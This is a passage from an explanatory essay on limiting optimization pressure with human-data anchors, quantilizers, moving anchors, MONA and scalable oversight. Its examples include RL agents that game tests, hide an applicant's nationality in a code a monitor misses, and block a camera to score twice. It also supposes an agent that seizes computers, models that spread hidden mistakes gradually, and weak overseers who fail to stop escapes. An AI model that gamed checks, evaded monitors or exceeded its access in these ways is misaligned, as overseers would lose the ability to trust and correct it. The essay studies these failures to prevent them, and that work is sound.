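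The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test because both programs used the same learning algorithm and network design, but it is still imperfect because AlphaGo Master also relied on hand-designed features. In the most direct comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, overtook that network within 24 hours, but the network had never been trained to win.

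Silver and colleagues write that human data may impose a ceiling on performance, and their results support this for a system that only imitates. Starting from human data is much less restrictive. AlphaGo Master began with human games, but nothing required it to stay close to those games once it started playing against itself, and it beat the best professionals 60–0.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it still often chose the same moves as professionals. The three-day network's first choice matched a professional's move 49.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the larger 40-day network and 54.3% for the network that had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human corner sequences before it played new ones more often. So a player can be far stronger than any person while agreeing with professionals about half the time, which fits the earlier argument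 that superhuman results can contain many familiar parts.

#### Why Go tells us little about safety

The hidden harm of a Go move is zero, because only the result matters and the score already records it. Nothing on the board is like the vases that a tidying robot might break. Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's hidden harm is therefore zero for any q, and even a pure maximizer with no human data is safe in Go.

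AlphaGo Zero's scorer could be wrong, since its network had to estimate who was winning mid-game. But it could play millions of games to the end and correct its estimates against the true results. Losing these games harmed nobody, whereas a system that designs drug trials or runs a power grid can't safely learn from millions of failures.

### When people are part of the game

An exact score can still be a poor guide when success depends on what other people do. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 to win outright, which is very difficult without help, so players support each other's units and then betray each other. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, and communicate only through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, a player with $C_i$ centres scores

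$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Four survivors with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centres would score about 34%, 22%, 22% and 22%. Nobody disputes these scores, but learning to maximize them through self-play doesn't teach a program to cooperate with people.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how Diplomacy differs from Go. In a balanced two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect self-play leads to a strategy that won't lose on average against anyone. Games that involve cooperation have no such guarantee, because players can cooperate under many conventions and people use only a few. Language is one such convention, and programs that invented a language together would almost certainly not invent English.

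An earlier program called DORA, for example, learned Diplomacy from scratch and reached a superhuman level in a two-player version. With seven players, it did well against copies of itself but poorly against other opponents.

#### Searching close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that adds a KL penalty to the search itself. Before each turn, the program repeatedly samples moves for all seven players and calculates how well each of its own moves would do against the others. Its policy approaches the best one under an ordinary KL penalty, with a network that imitates people as the base model and $\lambda$ in place of β. But here a move's score depends on what the other players do, and the program assumes they also stay close to human play.

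Against six copies of the imitator, piKL with $\lambda$ = 0.1 scored 1.4 times as much as a seventh copy would have, and it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better. A mild anchor therefore improved performance, unlike in Go, where the strongest program was trained without human data. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

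A little optimization can make a model better at predicting what people do. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took a network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 and predicts 53.2% of their moves. Adding a search anchored to the network raised this to 54.3%, and a similar search in Go raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the network with search also won over 90% of its games against the network alone. Search may improve accuracy because people look ahead in a way that the network imitates badly. When the anchor was too weak, the search predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone.

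#### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues combined this search with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. It models the other players as a mixture of types, some who play much like typical people and some who care more about their score. It then chooses its own moves with a very weak penalty.

Two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and a program called BRBot, played in a tournament of 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each program played 50 games against six people at a time, so an equal share of the points was 14.3%. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

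| Program | Human data in training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchors every player, including itself | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but sometimes with a much weaker penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Predicts the other players only | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

A person who played 13 games came second. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

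BRBot's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing how *other* people play. Diplodocus itself was barely restrained. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, piKL's divergence from the human policy is at most the highest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. If scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats per turn for $\lambda$ = 0.1. But after the first turn, Diplodocus chose its moves with $\lambda$ = 0.0001, which raises the limit to 10,000 nats, too high to be useful. The Diplomacy results are good evidence that human data helps a program work with people, but they don't test whether an anchor can prevent disasters.

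The tournament paper also shows that starting from human games isn't enough in Diplomacy. One program began with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play, and it drifted away from how humans play. In a separate contest among programs, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

### Half an hour of human driving

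Driving also depends on conventions, and mistakes can kill people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drive by self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The score included no reward for patience or giving way.

Researchers first trained a network to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving, then used it as an anchor while training a car through about 63 years of simulated driving. They tested the trained car in 10,000 new nine-second scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

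| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination with no collision and without leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Mainly imitation, with 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

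Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The collisions became less dangerous, though. Among those the researchers analysed, 23.3% of collisions without an anchor involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% of collisions with an anchored policy.

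The anchored cars also took longer to arrive, 64 time steps on average instead of 38. They kept a greater distance from other cars, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in. This supports Marks's argument that human behaviour reflects values nobody wrote into the score. People usually aren't trying to arrive as quickly as possible, and the cars learned some of this from very little data. But resembling people isn't enough by itself. The model trained mainly by imitation drove most like the recorded drivers, yet it caused more collisions than the anchored cars and often failed to reach its destination.

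Cornelisse and colleagues measured divergence in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty, averaging over the anchor's actions instead of the trained policy's. Suppose a policy copies the anchor half of the time and otherwise does something the anchor never does. The usual penalty would be infinite, but theirs is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Their penalty mainly discourages a policy from dropping human habits, and does not reliably prevent it from adopting new and dangerous ones.

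The test is also limited because recorded drivers, unlike real people, can't brake or swerve in response to the simulated car. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the anchored cars rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question how far their results apply to real roads.

### Proofs and programs

Mathematics is closer to Go, because software can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or how. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

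AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, a scorer runs the new versions, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. One result was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. This is a small superhuman result, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the algebra.

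Both systems use models trained on human text, much as AlphaGo's search used a network trained on human games. The human data makes a useful proposal more likely, but verification is enough to make a proof trustworthy. An anchor that kept proofs similar to human ones would therefore exclude some valid proofs without making the others more reliable.

#### The right claim

A proof checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so somebody has to check that it states the intended problem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them. Small mistakes in translation can change the meaning. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula that works in ordinary arithmetic may be false there.

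Suppose we want to prove that every number with property A also has property B, but we define A wrongly, so that no number has it. The formal statement is then true only because it applies to no numbers. An optimizer could prove it in a few lines, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. This is reward hacking even with a perfect checker, because the error is in the statement we gave it to check.

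The remedy is for people to read the statement and its definitions carefully. That is still much less work than reading everything, since a proof of 10,000 lines may establish a claim that fits on one page. For a proof in ordinary language, a person or another model has to judge the argument as well, and they may miss a subtle mistake. A large collection of AI-written mathematics can contain both kinds of proof, so for each result we need to know whether software checked the proof and whether anyone checked the formal statement.

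Checking exactly whether a program passes its tests gives only an approximate measure of whether it does its intended job. The algebra proves that the matrix method works for all inputs, but most software tests cover only some of them. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If an optimizer has access to the tests, it may write a program that only stores the expected answers.

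#### What happened on the way

A correct answer also doesn't show how the system got it. AlphaGo Zero could only place stones or pass, and a proof-writing system that can only send lines of Lean to a checker is almost as restricted. But an AI agent with internet access could take over other people's computers to speed up its search for a proof, and the checker would still accept the proof.

An exact checker removes errors in the score, but it does not remove hidden harm. Some of that harm comes from how people use a correct result, as they could with a valid method for breaking a widely used form of encryption.

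One possible compromise is to let the system write any proof but anchor its other actions, such as running commands or contacting other computers. The anchor would then heavily penalize strange commands but not strange lemmas. This division suits proofs, which do nothing until someone uses them. It is harder to apply to programs, because running one is an action. For example, a program rewarded for speed might get the best score by altering the clock that times it.

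## Can the anchor be moved outward in small steps?

Where nobody can check success exactly, a developer might still exceed human performance gradually. The developer would optimize a model a little, train a new base model on its best outputs, anchor the next round of optimization to the new model, and repeat. Each round stays close to the last, but the *moving anchor* can end up far from human data.

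### Learning from its own attempts

Marks calls his version *online generative modelling*. It starts with a model that imitates high-scoring people. The model then makes its own attempts at the task, and the developer adds these to the data it imitates. When the developer asks for a top 5% score, the score required rises as the attempts improve. Marks prefers a percentile target because it makes each round a quantilizer. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, he compares the process to an art student who first copies great artists, then increasingly her own past work, until she has a style of her own.

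The idea comes from Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*. They train a decision transformer, the network that predicts actions from a requested score, and fill a buffer with the highest-scoring recordings. They then repeat four steps:

1. Request a high score and let the network make one complete attempt, with enough randomness to try new actions.
2. Replace the oldest attempt in the buffer with the new one.
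3. Label the new attempt with the score it earned, not the score requested.
4. Train the network on the buffer.

If this goes on long enough, none of the original recordings remain. Marks suggests that human recordings could instead always make up a fixed share of the data, such as half.

After 200,000 steps of practice, the average score on eight simulated robot tasks rose from about 69 to 76, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. One of the two Hopper tasks accounted for over half of the total gain, and no task reached 100. The original recordings in the experiment came from AI policies, so we can't infer from it how long the influence of human behaviour would last.

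Some details are discouraging for safety. On Hopper, percentile targets like the ones Marks prefers did worse than a fixed target of twice the expert's score. Before practice, the network's score rose with the requested score over most of the range, but afterwards almost any request produced the same score, so a developer could no longer get the earlier behaviour back by requesting a lower score.

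Later work relies less on imitation. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that the method works poorly when the original data have low scores, and that adding updates from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm helps. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) uses only reinforcement learning updates. Marks had warned that fine-tuning an imitator with ordinary reinforcement learning would solve the performance problem but probably ruin the safety advantages.

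### Imitating a search

*Expert iteration* is the general name for the cycle that trained AlphaGo Zero, in which a network learns to imitate a search that it also guides. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) tests it on the board game Hex. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi by the same method.

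Looking ahead can reveal a strong move that the network would rarely have played, so a round of expert iteration can improve on the network faster than choosing among its own moves. The rules of these games determine who wins, so the results show whether the improvement is real. Language models need another test, such as whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem, kept only the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them in a later round of fine-tuning.

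### Replacing the reference model

Developers can also move the anchor during reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by changing the reference model from which they measure divergence. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a soft update, which shifts the reference slightly toward the current policy at every step, and a hard update, which replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps.

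DeepSeek used hard updates to train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. Training lasted 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek explains that a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances this freedom with stable training, but it doesn't give limiting harmful behaviour as a reason.

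*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a less regular schedule for replacing the reference. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate training, so the policy changed less and less. They replaced the reference when test scores fell or stopped improving, and progress resumed. The fixed anchor had therefore held back performance, even with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001.

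### A person helped by the last model

Christiano's version has no score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it *iterated amplification*, also known as iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers. In amplification, the person takes on harder questions by splitting them into parts, giving the parts to the model and combining its replies. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the answers the person gives with this help, and it becomes the assistant in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the current model also inspect the model being trained whenever its target changes.

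Suppose the person spends an hour on each question and can ask the assistant ten other questions. If an answer from the first model represents one hour of work, an answer from the second represents 11 hours, the third 111, and the sixth more than 111,000, or over 50 working years. The improvement comes from dividing up the work, so no round requires searching for an answer that people would almost never give.

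Mistakes multiply as well. If 1% of these hours contain a mistake that nobody catches, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the third model is right 33% of the time and the fourth is almost never right. The method therefore needs people who can recognize bad replies as well as combine good ones. Christiano and colleagues report that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic tasks, which are much easier to divide into exact parts than open-ended research. The overview of 11 proposals notes that a person needn't take part every time. Leaving people out saves labour but removes some of the fresh human judgment that distinguishes the method from a model learning from itself.

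### What the steps add up to

Suppose the scorer never changes and each new base model reproduces the last optimized policy exactly. As in the gradient regularization experiment described earlier, n rounds with a KL penalty then have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/n:

$$\pi_n(x)\propto\pi_{n-1}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Two rounds therefore loosen the cap on how much likelier an output can become exactly as halving β does.

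Quantilizers behave the same way. Keeping the top 10% six times is the same as keeping the top millionth once, so the earlier example of a cure has the same worst-case risk of catastrophe either way. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about drawing N samples and keeping the best. Doing this M times, with each round sampling from the distribution the previous round produced, is the same as keeping the best of $N^M$ samples from the original distribution. For example, ten rounds of keeping the better of two samples are equivalent to keeping the best of 1,024 once.

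Small steps can also hide how far the policy has moved. Suppose base scores follow a normal distribution and β equals one standard deviation. Each round then raises the average score by one standard deviation, and the new policy diverges from the previous one by only 0.5 nats. After ten rounds, the divergence from the original model is 50 nats, not 5, because it grows with the square of the number of rounds.

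So small steps add no protection by themselves, but they reduce the computing power needed for strong selection. Choosing the top millionth directly takes about a million samples per answer, while each of the six smaller rounds takes about ten samples for every one it keeps. This largely answers Jermyn's objection that quantilizers need too much computing power, but it also removes a practical barrier to dangerous amounts of selection.

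Sessa and colleagues tested the equivalence on text summaries. Repeatedly imitating the best of 2 or 4 samples gave essentially the same trade-off between score and divergence as single rounds with 4, 8 or 16 samples. The single rounds soon stopped improving, but the repeated rounds continued to improve. Google DeepMind used a refined version of the method to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

Real training doesn't match the algebra exactly. With Gemma 7B, an anchor that moved slightly at every step led to the same score as one replaced every 50 steps, but the model diverged less from the original. Replacing the anchor also improved true reward in the gradient regularization experiment. How the anchor moves can therefore matter, but neither result provides a guarantee.

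Imperfect copying can also make things worse. A new base model may give some probability to outputs that the previous policy would never produce, and the next round can select them. Taylor's limit doesn't cover these outputs.

### New information between rounds

The algebra changes if people improve the scorer between rounds. If round i uses the scorer $r_i$, the final weights are

$$\pi_n(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i(x)\right)$$

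This equals one round at β/n with the average of all the scorers. If four scorers make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is half that of a single scorer, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all four share, such as overrating the same thing.

The effect of an early mistake also persists. If the first scorer gives an output three points too many, later scorers have to give it three points too few to cancel the error. With a quantilizer, later rounds can't bring back an output that an early round discarded.

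*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining the scorer. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons between pairs of answers from the latest policy, trained a new scorer on them and optimized a policy against it. A larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. The scorers became harder to exploit, especially when trained on the comparisons from every round. Most designs gained little after the third round, and in all of them the policy still exploited the scorer slightly after the fourth.

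Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable option, and it leaves the anchor in place while improving only the scorer. This limited how far optimization could go, but policies that continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from early exploitation of the scorer. The finding supports retraining the scorer more than moving the anchor. However, the policy had only 410 million parameters, and the simulated judge was consistent, while real people can be misled in new ways as a model improves.

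Pauses also let people fix problems that nobody anticipated. In NVIDIA's third training run, answers suddenly became much longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The researchers ended the run and added a penalty for answers that didn't finish properly. They caught the problem because they were tracking answer length, but they might not have noticed if the model had learned to mislead them.

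### How quickly could a bad habit spread?

If harmful strategies spread slowly, as Marks expects, how long people have to notice them depends on the size of the steps. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion and always gets the highest score, and each new base model copies the selected outputs exactly.

| Share of outputs kept each round | Rounds until the exploit makes up 1% of outputs | Further rounds until it makes up all of them |
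|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 50% | about 23 | about 7 |
| 90% | about 153 | about 44 |

The total amount of selection is the same in every row, but smaller steps give people more chances to inspect the outputs. Once the exploit makes up 1% of outputs, someone who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. That is a useful warning if the outputs are written plans and the reader can recognize the exploit, but if the system carries out its plans, the first example may already be a disaster.

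A commenter on Marks's post argued that a single success could change the model's behaviour immediately. Marks replied with the example of an agent that imitates the top 5% of its last 10,000 attempts and has found an exploit by chance in one of them. The other 499 of the top 500 attempts did not use the exploit, so a model that always used it would predict them very badly. Training should therefore make the exploit only slightly more likely.

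The commenter answered that a capable model learns about its environment as well as its own habits. If scores had always been around 100 and then one attempt scored 10,000, the model might conclude that the top 5% was much higher than it had seemed, and change strategy immediately. Marks pointed out that a program calculates the target from the recorded scores, and that the network imitates past attempts with similar scores instead of trying to reach the target by any means.

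Marks's reply is convincing for percentile targets, since one extreme score hardly changes the 95th percentile. It is weaker for the fixed target that worked better in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. If an exploit is the first attempt to earn twice the expert's score, it is the only example of what the developer is requesting, so the model could switch to it quickly. The commenter also noted that a model trained on text could read about an exploit, so the exploit wouldn't have to begin as a rare accident.

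Evidence from language models is mixed on whether behavior changes gradually during training. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, but it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when rechecking its work. Its accuracy and answer length also jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Kwa and colleagues' model used "the" a little too often before it began repeating the word endlessly, which would have given an attentive developer some warning. All of these changes are easy to count and none involved deception, so they are weak evidence about how deception would spread.

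Moving the anchor gradually may still produce a dangerous model. In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Marks suggested always asking the model for the research of a "pretty good" biologist, while online training gradually raises the standard for "pretty good". He didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought it might avoid a sudden switch from a human author to an AI one, and preferred it to asking for superhuman work directly. But he found it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a very dangerous misaligned model.

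His doubt seems justified, because people could approve every step of such a path. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 1% of its answers, and the rate rises by a tenth each round. After 40 rounds it is about 45%. To reliably detect the first increase, from 1% to 1.1%, people would need more than 100,000 answers from each model. After seven rounds the rate has nearly doubled. People could detect that with a few thousand answers from each model, but only if they compare the latest model with the original instead of the previous one.

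## What keeps a moving anchor tied to human judgment?

People can't compare every output of every new model with what they originally wanted, so a moving anchor needs something to stand in for human judgment between checks. The stand-in that requires the least human effort is the model's own judgment. Others are people's choices among its outputs, a permanent share of human data, and overseers who approve each step. Each allows a different amount of drift.

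### A model that labels its own data

Research on *gradual domain adaptation* studies what happens to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, when its inputs slowly change and the new ones are unlabelled. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to tell male from female students in high school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was right 98% of the time on other portraits from those years, but only 75% of the time on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later portraits raised this to 77%. When it instead worked through the years in between, labelling and retraining on one batch at a time, it reached 84%.

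Small steps helped because most of the classifier's labels were still right after a small change. But any wrong labels became part of the next round's training data. Kumar and colleagues prove that after T steps the classifier's loss, a number between 0 and 1 that counts mistakes and unconfident answers, is at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}(\alpha_0+\text{sampling error})$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the initial loss, $\rho$ is the size of each shift, and $1/R$ is the margin the classifier tries to keep between the examples and the boundary that separates the categories. Because the shift must be smaller than the margin, the fraction is at least 2, and the limit on the loss at least doubles with every step. This growth isn't just the result of a loose proof, since the paper also gives an example in which the loss itself can double every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data.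 In that example, a loss of 0.01 could reach 0.5 after 14 steps.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a milder limit under more general assumptions. Leaving out the smaller terms, the final error is at most

$$\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial error, $\Delta$ is the average shift per step and n is the number of unlabelled examples at each step. The error limit now grows in proportion to the number of steps. The two results are compatible, because an error that doubles from a tiny starting value can stay below a straight line until it is already large.

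The product $T\Delta$ is the total distance travelled. Splitting a fixed distance into smaller steps doesn't reduce it, and each extra step adds sampling error. On four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

Small steps may help even less when the anchor moves by selection. Kumar and colleagues find that gradual self-training works when each example changes slightly, as when a handwritten digit rotates by a few degrees. It didn't help when they instead mixed in more and more of the final images. Selecting high-scoring outputs is like the second case, because it makes rare outputs common without changing them. If a scorer misjudges an exploit, the rounds in between contain only ordinary outputs and a growing number of copies of the exploit, with no halfway versions to learn from.

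### When people choose the outputs

People can supply new judgments by choosing which outputs the next model learns from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that this already happens without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users pick one to enlarge, and some of the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets.

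They assume that a person who sees K outputs picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is how much people like output $x$. If K is very large, each round works like training to maximize $r(x)$ with a KL penalty of β = 1, and t rounds are equivalent to one round of that training with β = 1/t. This happens even though nobody has built a scorer or chosen a penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each model learns only from these choices and copies its training data perfectly, the process converges to the outputs people like most among those the first model could produce. These outputs keep the relative proportions the first model gave them, and all others disappear, even those people like only slightly less.

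The researchers tested this on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. When a simulated judge preferred aeroplanes, the generator was drawing almost nothing else within ten rounds. Another judge preferred pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, regardless of class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the data in each round, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average rating rose and then levelled off.

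### A fixed share of human data

This result seems to support Marks's suggestion of keeping a fixed share of human recordings in the data. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, he proposes it to stop an agent from gradually coming to treat deception and reward hacking as normal.

Let a be the share of human data and q the fraction of the model's outputs that the developer keeps. Write $M_t$ for the largest factor by which any output has become likelier than in the human data after t rounds. Selection multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/q, and selected outputs make up only 1 − a of the new data. Therefore

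$$M_{t+1}\le a+\frac{1-a}{q}\,M_t$$

If q is greater than 1 − a, the multiplier on $M_t$ is below one and the growth dies out. Setting $M_{t+1}$ equal to $M_t$ gives the value it can never exceed:

$$M^*=\frac{aq}{a+q-1}$$

With a = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this is 0.3/0.1, or 3. Ferbach and colleagues use the same argument in a proof, with K in place of 1/q. When people choose among four pictures, the chosen pictures must make up less than a quarter of the data. If they make up a fifth, no picture can become more than four times as likely as it was at the start, and the KL divergence stays below ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

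The next table uses half human data and shows how much likelier the highest-scoring outputs become while they are still rare.

| Outputs kept each round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | Never more than 3 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 6 times | Rises by 0.5 each round |
| 10% | 5.5 times | 140.5 times | 11 million times | Rises about fivefold each round |

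With the settings in the top row, human data keeps the moving anchor safe by preventing it from moving very far. Taylor's theorem applies with 3 in place of 1/q, so an exploit with a base probability of one in a billion never becomes more likely than three in a billion. But the same limit holds a cure with a base probability of one in a million to at most three in a million. A developer could get this limit by choosing once from the best third of human outputs.

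In the bottom row, the protection fails. An exploit that starts at one in a billion and always gets the top score makes up 1% of outputs after ten rounds, or after seven without human data. After 13 rounds it fills the whole selected half. It can't spread further because the other half is still human, but an agent that cheats half the time is still unsafe. To keep only the top 10% and preserve the protection, a developer needs human data to make up more than 90% of each round. At 95%, no output can become more than 1.9 times as likely as it was at the start.

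These are worst cases, because people who only slightly prefer one picture don't increase its share by the full factor. A loop can therefore remain stable even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. People also have to choose honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from attackers who manipulated the selection.

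### Measuring safety before each step

The fixed share limits every kind of change. A more selective rule would let the system move wherever people have established that moving is safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system without trying unsafe settings, takes this approach. It starts with a setting known to be safe and uses measurements to expand outward from there.

Suppose a chemical reactor is safe up to a pressure of 10 bar, and engineers can adjust only its temperature. At 100°C they measure 6 bar, and they know that each extra degree adds at most 0.2 bar, so they can safely try anything up to 120°C. If they then measure 8 bar at 120°C, they can go to 130°C. With exact measurements, this process never tries an unsafe temperature. If the measurements are noisy, the algorithm leaves a margin for error, and its safety guarantee holds only with high probability. The search finds nearly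 the best setting it can reach this way, but it won't cross a dangerous range to reach a better setting on the other side.

This procedure moves the anchor outward with a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a gauge that measures safety itself, rather than a high score or resemblance to the previous model. If the gauge reads 3 bar too low, the same procedure can cause an explosion. The engineers also need to know how quickly safety can change. For written plans, nobody has such a gauge or knows that rate. Changing one word in a command can turn a backup into a deletion, so two plans can look almost identical but differ greatly in safety.

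### Approving a step before seeing its result

Where people can't measure safety, they may still be able to predict whether an action is sensible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on such predictions. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if high rewards follow it, even if nobody understands why they do. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

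$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which an early action could make later cheating pay.

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent |
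|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that a trivial program would pass |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in a code that a monitor misses |
| Push a block to a goal in a simple simulated world | Block the camera that ends the task, then score twice |

MONA prevented the cheating in all three. In the programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash earned its first reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the good tests. Easy tests increase the reward only in the second step, and MONA doesn't use that reward to train the first step.

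Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the method removes any incentive to influence situations and rewards after the current step. The incentive to influence the approval itself remains. An agent could still learn to flatter the overseer or give a persuasive but false explanation, if it can do so in a single action. It might also cheat for reasons that don't come from reinforcement learning, such as a character it learned from human text.

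An agent trained with MONA can miss good strategies whose value people can't foresee. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players, and Farquhar and colleagues say no human overseer could have predicted how good it was, so an agent trained with MONA would have had no reason to learn it. Overseers can improve their predictions with prediction markets or whole research projects, because they don't have to make them while the agent is acting. Even noisy predictions worked well in some of the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues think the method could still produce strongly superhuman agents, but in early 2025 they advised against using it on existing systems, because the risks it prevents were still small compared with the performance that might be lost.

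Repeating the method over many rounds creates another difficulty, because overseers will want to approve more of whatever worked last time. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating could return when approval depended on results. If a strategy worked by deceiving the overseers, its success may lead them to approve it in the next round.

### Judging a stronger system

Approval in advance is only as good as the overseer's understanding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising control over it, and defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen even if people have the necessary skill and tools, because a company may decide that using them costs too much.

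In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a weaker AI overseer would cope with a stronger system trying to defeat it. They had language models compete in four games and fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, where a 400-point advantage means winning about ten contests in eleven. They then calculated the chance that oversight would succeed if the overseer were rated 400 points below the system in general ability.

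| What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judge which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

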